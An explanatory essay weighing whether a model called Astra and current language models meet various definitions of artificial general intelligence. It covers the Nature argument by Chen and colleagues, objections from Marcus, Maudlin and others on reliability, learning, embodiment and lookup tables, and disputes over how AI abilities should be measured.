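| Imitation Game (Turing) | Pass for a person in conversation | Probably meets it, judging by earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Indirect, from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Beats the human baseline if its reasoning is preserved |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most valuable work | Falls short on tests of office and professional work |
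| Ten cognitive abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Match a well-educated adult | Indirect: GPT-5 fell short in 2025 |
| Marcus–Brundage list | Do at least eight of ten varied tasks | Not met, in Halperin's view |
| Coffee Test (Wozniak) | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | No direct test, and it would need a robot |
| Robot Student Test | Earn a university degree as a student | No direct test of the whole course |

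There is strong evidence that AI can pass the Imitation Game. In a March 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. But the test may be too easy, because much weaker chatbots have reportedly passed versions of it by exploiting gullible judges.

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of tasks he had written with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that it could manage at least simple new games. But hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so the list is partly a test of exceptional talent.

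AGI Society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra then formalised and checked it. A company can therefore have an impressive range of abilities even if no single model has them all.

### The argument that human-level AI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful case that AGI had arrived. Four researchers, including philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, published it as a comment in *Nature* seven months before Astra.

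They assume that people have general intelligence, setting aside the view that it doesn't exist. General intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. It can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person can do everything and even experts make mistakes in their own fields. It also doesn't require a humanlike brain, or abilities beyond those of any person, which would be superintelligence.

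People also judge one another's intelligence from what they say and do. Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way, and they describe three tiers of evidence. Erika Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the argument, describes the lowest as basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people achieve. The best language models had already reached the lower two tiers, and Chen and colleagues argue that this evidence should be enough for an AI if it is enough for a person.

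The case has become stronger since February. AI has solved famous mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades, which comes close to the top tier, at least in mathematics.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a similar argument in 2023, based on much weaker models. Agüera y Arcas thinks a model has to learn so much about the world to predict text that learning language makes every other mental task possible. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Language and thought are more separate in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. He argues that language models have no such separation.

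### Uneven, unreliable and forgetful

People's abilities are uneven too, but in a different way. A lawyer who can't do calculus never learned it or has forgotten it, but nearly any adult can follow a long conversation and recall it the next week. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that Astra could be caught failing at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Hassabis requires an AGI to be fairly consistent across the whole range of human abilities.

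In the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, a commenter compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory problems but are still generally intelligent. This is a good reply to the claim that a single gap rules out general intelligence. It doesn't support the claim that AI matches a well-educated adult, because most people with severe amnesia couldn't do a typical professional job.

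On reliability, Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and biases. But people can often tell when they don't know enough to answer. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a 2025 experiment in which people and language models judged the trustworthiness of news sources. The people and models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still tended to give confident answers.

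Newer models may be better at this. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user who was changing careers asked for a job-search website. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes without asking anything, but Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user wanted to move into. OpenAI chose that example, and other evidence is less favorable. Halperin had to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. Huxiu reports that an AI running a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Many intelligent people have also failed at running shops, so the loss doesn't prove that the system lacks general intelligence, but it is a reason not to call it a competent shopkeeper.

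A harder objection to answer is that language models need far more text than a child does to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but many people consider the ability to learn part of intelligence, and ARC Prize defines intelligence as that ability. Astra's results on the games partly answer the objection, because it can learn a new game from less experience than most people need. But it doesn't keep the shorthand it invents for one game when it starts the next, so it doesn't build up skill from game to game as a person would.

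Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, arguing that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were obscure rather than hard. That part of their case, written before this autumn's results, now looks weak.

### Bodies, goals and lookup tables

Chen and colleagues think it is biased to require a body for general intelligence. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him any less intelligent. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and some of those tasks involve moving around in the world. The alien might therefore be intelligent without meeting their definition of AGI.

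Most forecasters avoid this problem by leaving physical work out of their definitions. An AI that can't make coffee could still be AGI under LEAP's definition, but not under Metaculus's, which requires robotic ability.

Another commenter, Will Conner, argues that general intelligence may require a system to form its own goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if its answers were accurate, even if it spoke only when asked. Such an oracle may be intelligent, but it wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a highly autonomous system.

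The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A big enough lookup table, with a stored reply to every possible conversation, could behave exactly like a person without any intelligence of its own. People conclude that a stranger is intelligent partly because they know the stranger has a human brain. They can't rely on this with a computer, so Maudlin doesn't think it is biased to require more evidence that a computer is intelligent.

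Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can have different causes, so a test score can't show whether Astra thinks as people do. But a lookup table that stored every answer would be larger than the visible universe, and nobody thinks Astra contains one. Astra's success at unfamiliar games also makes it less likely that it is only repeating stored answers.

### What people could still dispute after agreeing on a definition

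Even if everyone agreed that an AGI has to match a well-educated adult, they would still have to decide whether to test a model alone or with its notes and tools. Bauschard points out that people rely on notebooks, software and colleagues, so it isn't obvious why an AI should have to do without them. Huxiu proposes measuring the same model in several setups, from no external memory to full access to tools, and reporting all the results. That would settle more than arguing over which single score to use.

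They could also disagree about whether to count tasks or wages. If an AI outperformed people in 55% of work tasks, but those tasks earned only 45% of wages, it would do "most" valuable work by the first measure but not by the second.

The quality of the evidence is also in question, because OpenAI produced many of Astra's scores itself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. That criticism doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because the settings that raised Astra's score gave it no hints about the games. Outsiders could check whether it applies to the other benchmarks by giving Astra new tasks of the same kind with plain instructions.

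More tests wouldn't settle whether a machine that behaves intelligently really is intelligent, but forecasts of AGI mostly don't depend on the answer. LEAP's AGI has to outperform professionals at their own work, whatever is going on inside it, and Astra is well short of that. Someone can therefore accept the argument in *Nature*, believe that machines have had general intelligence for years, and still expect LEAP's AGI in the 2050s.
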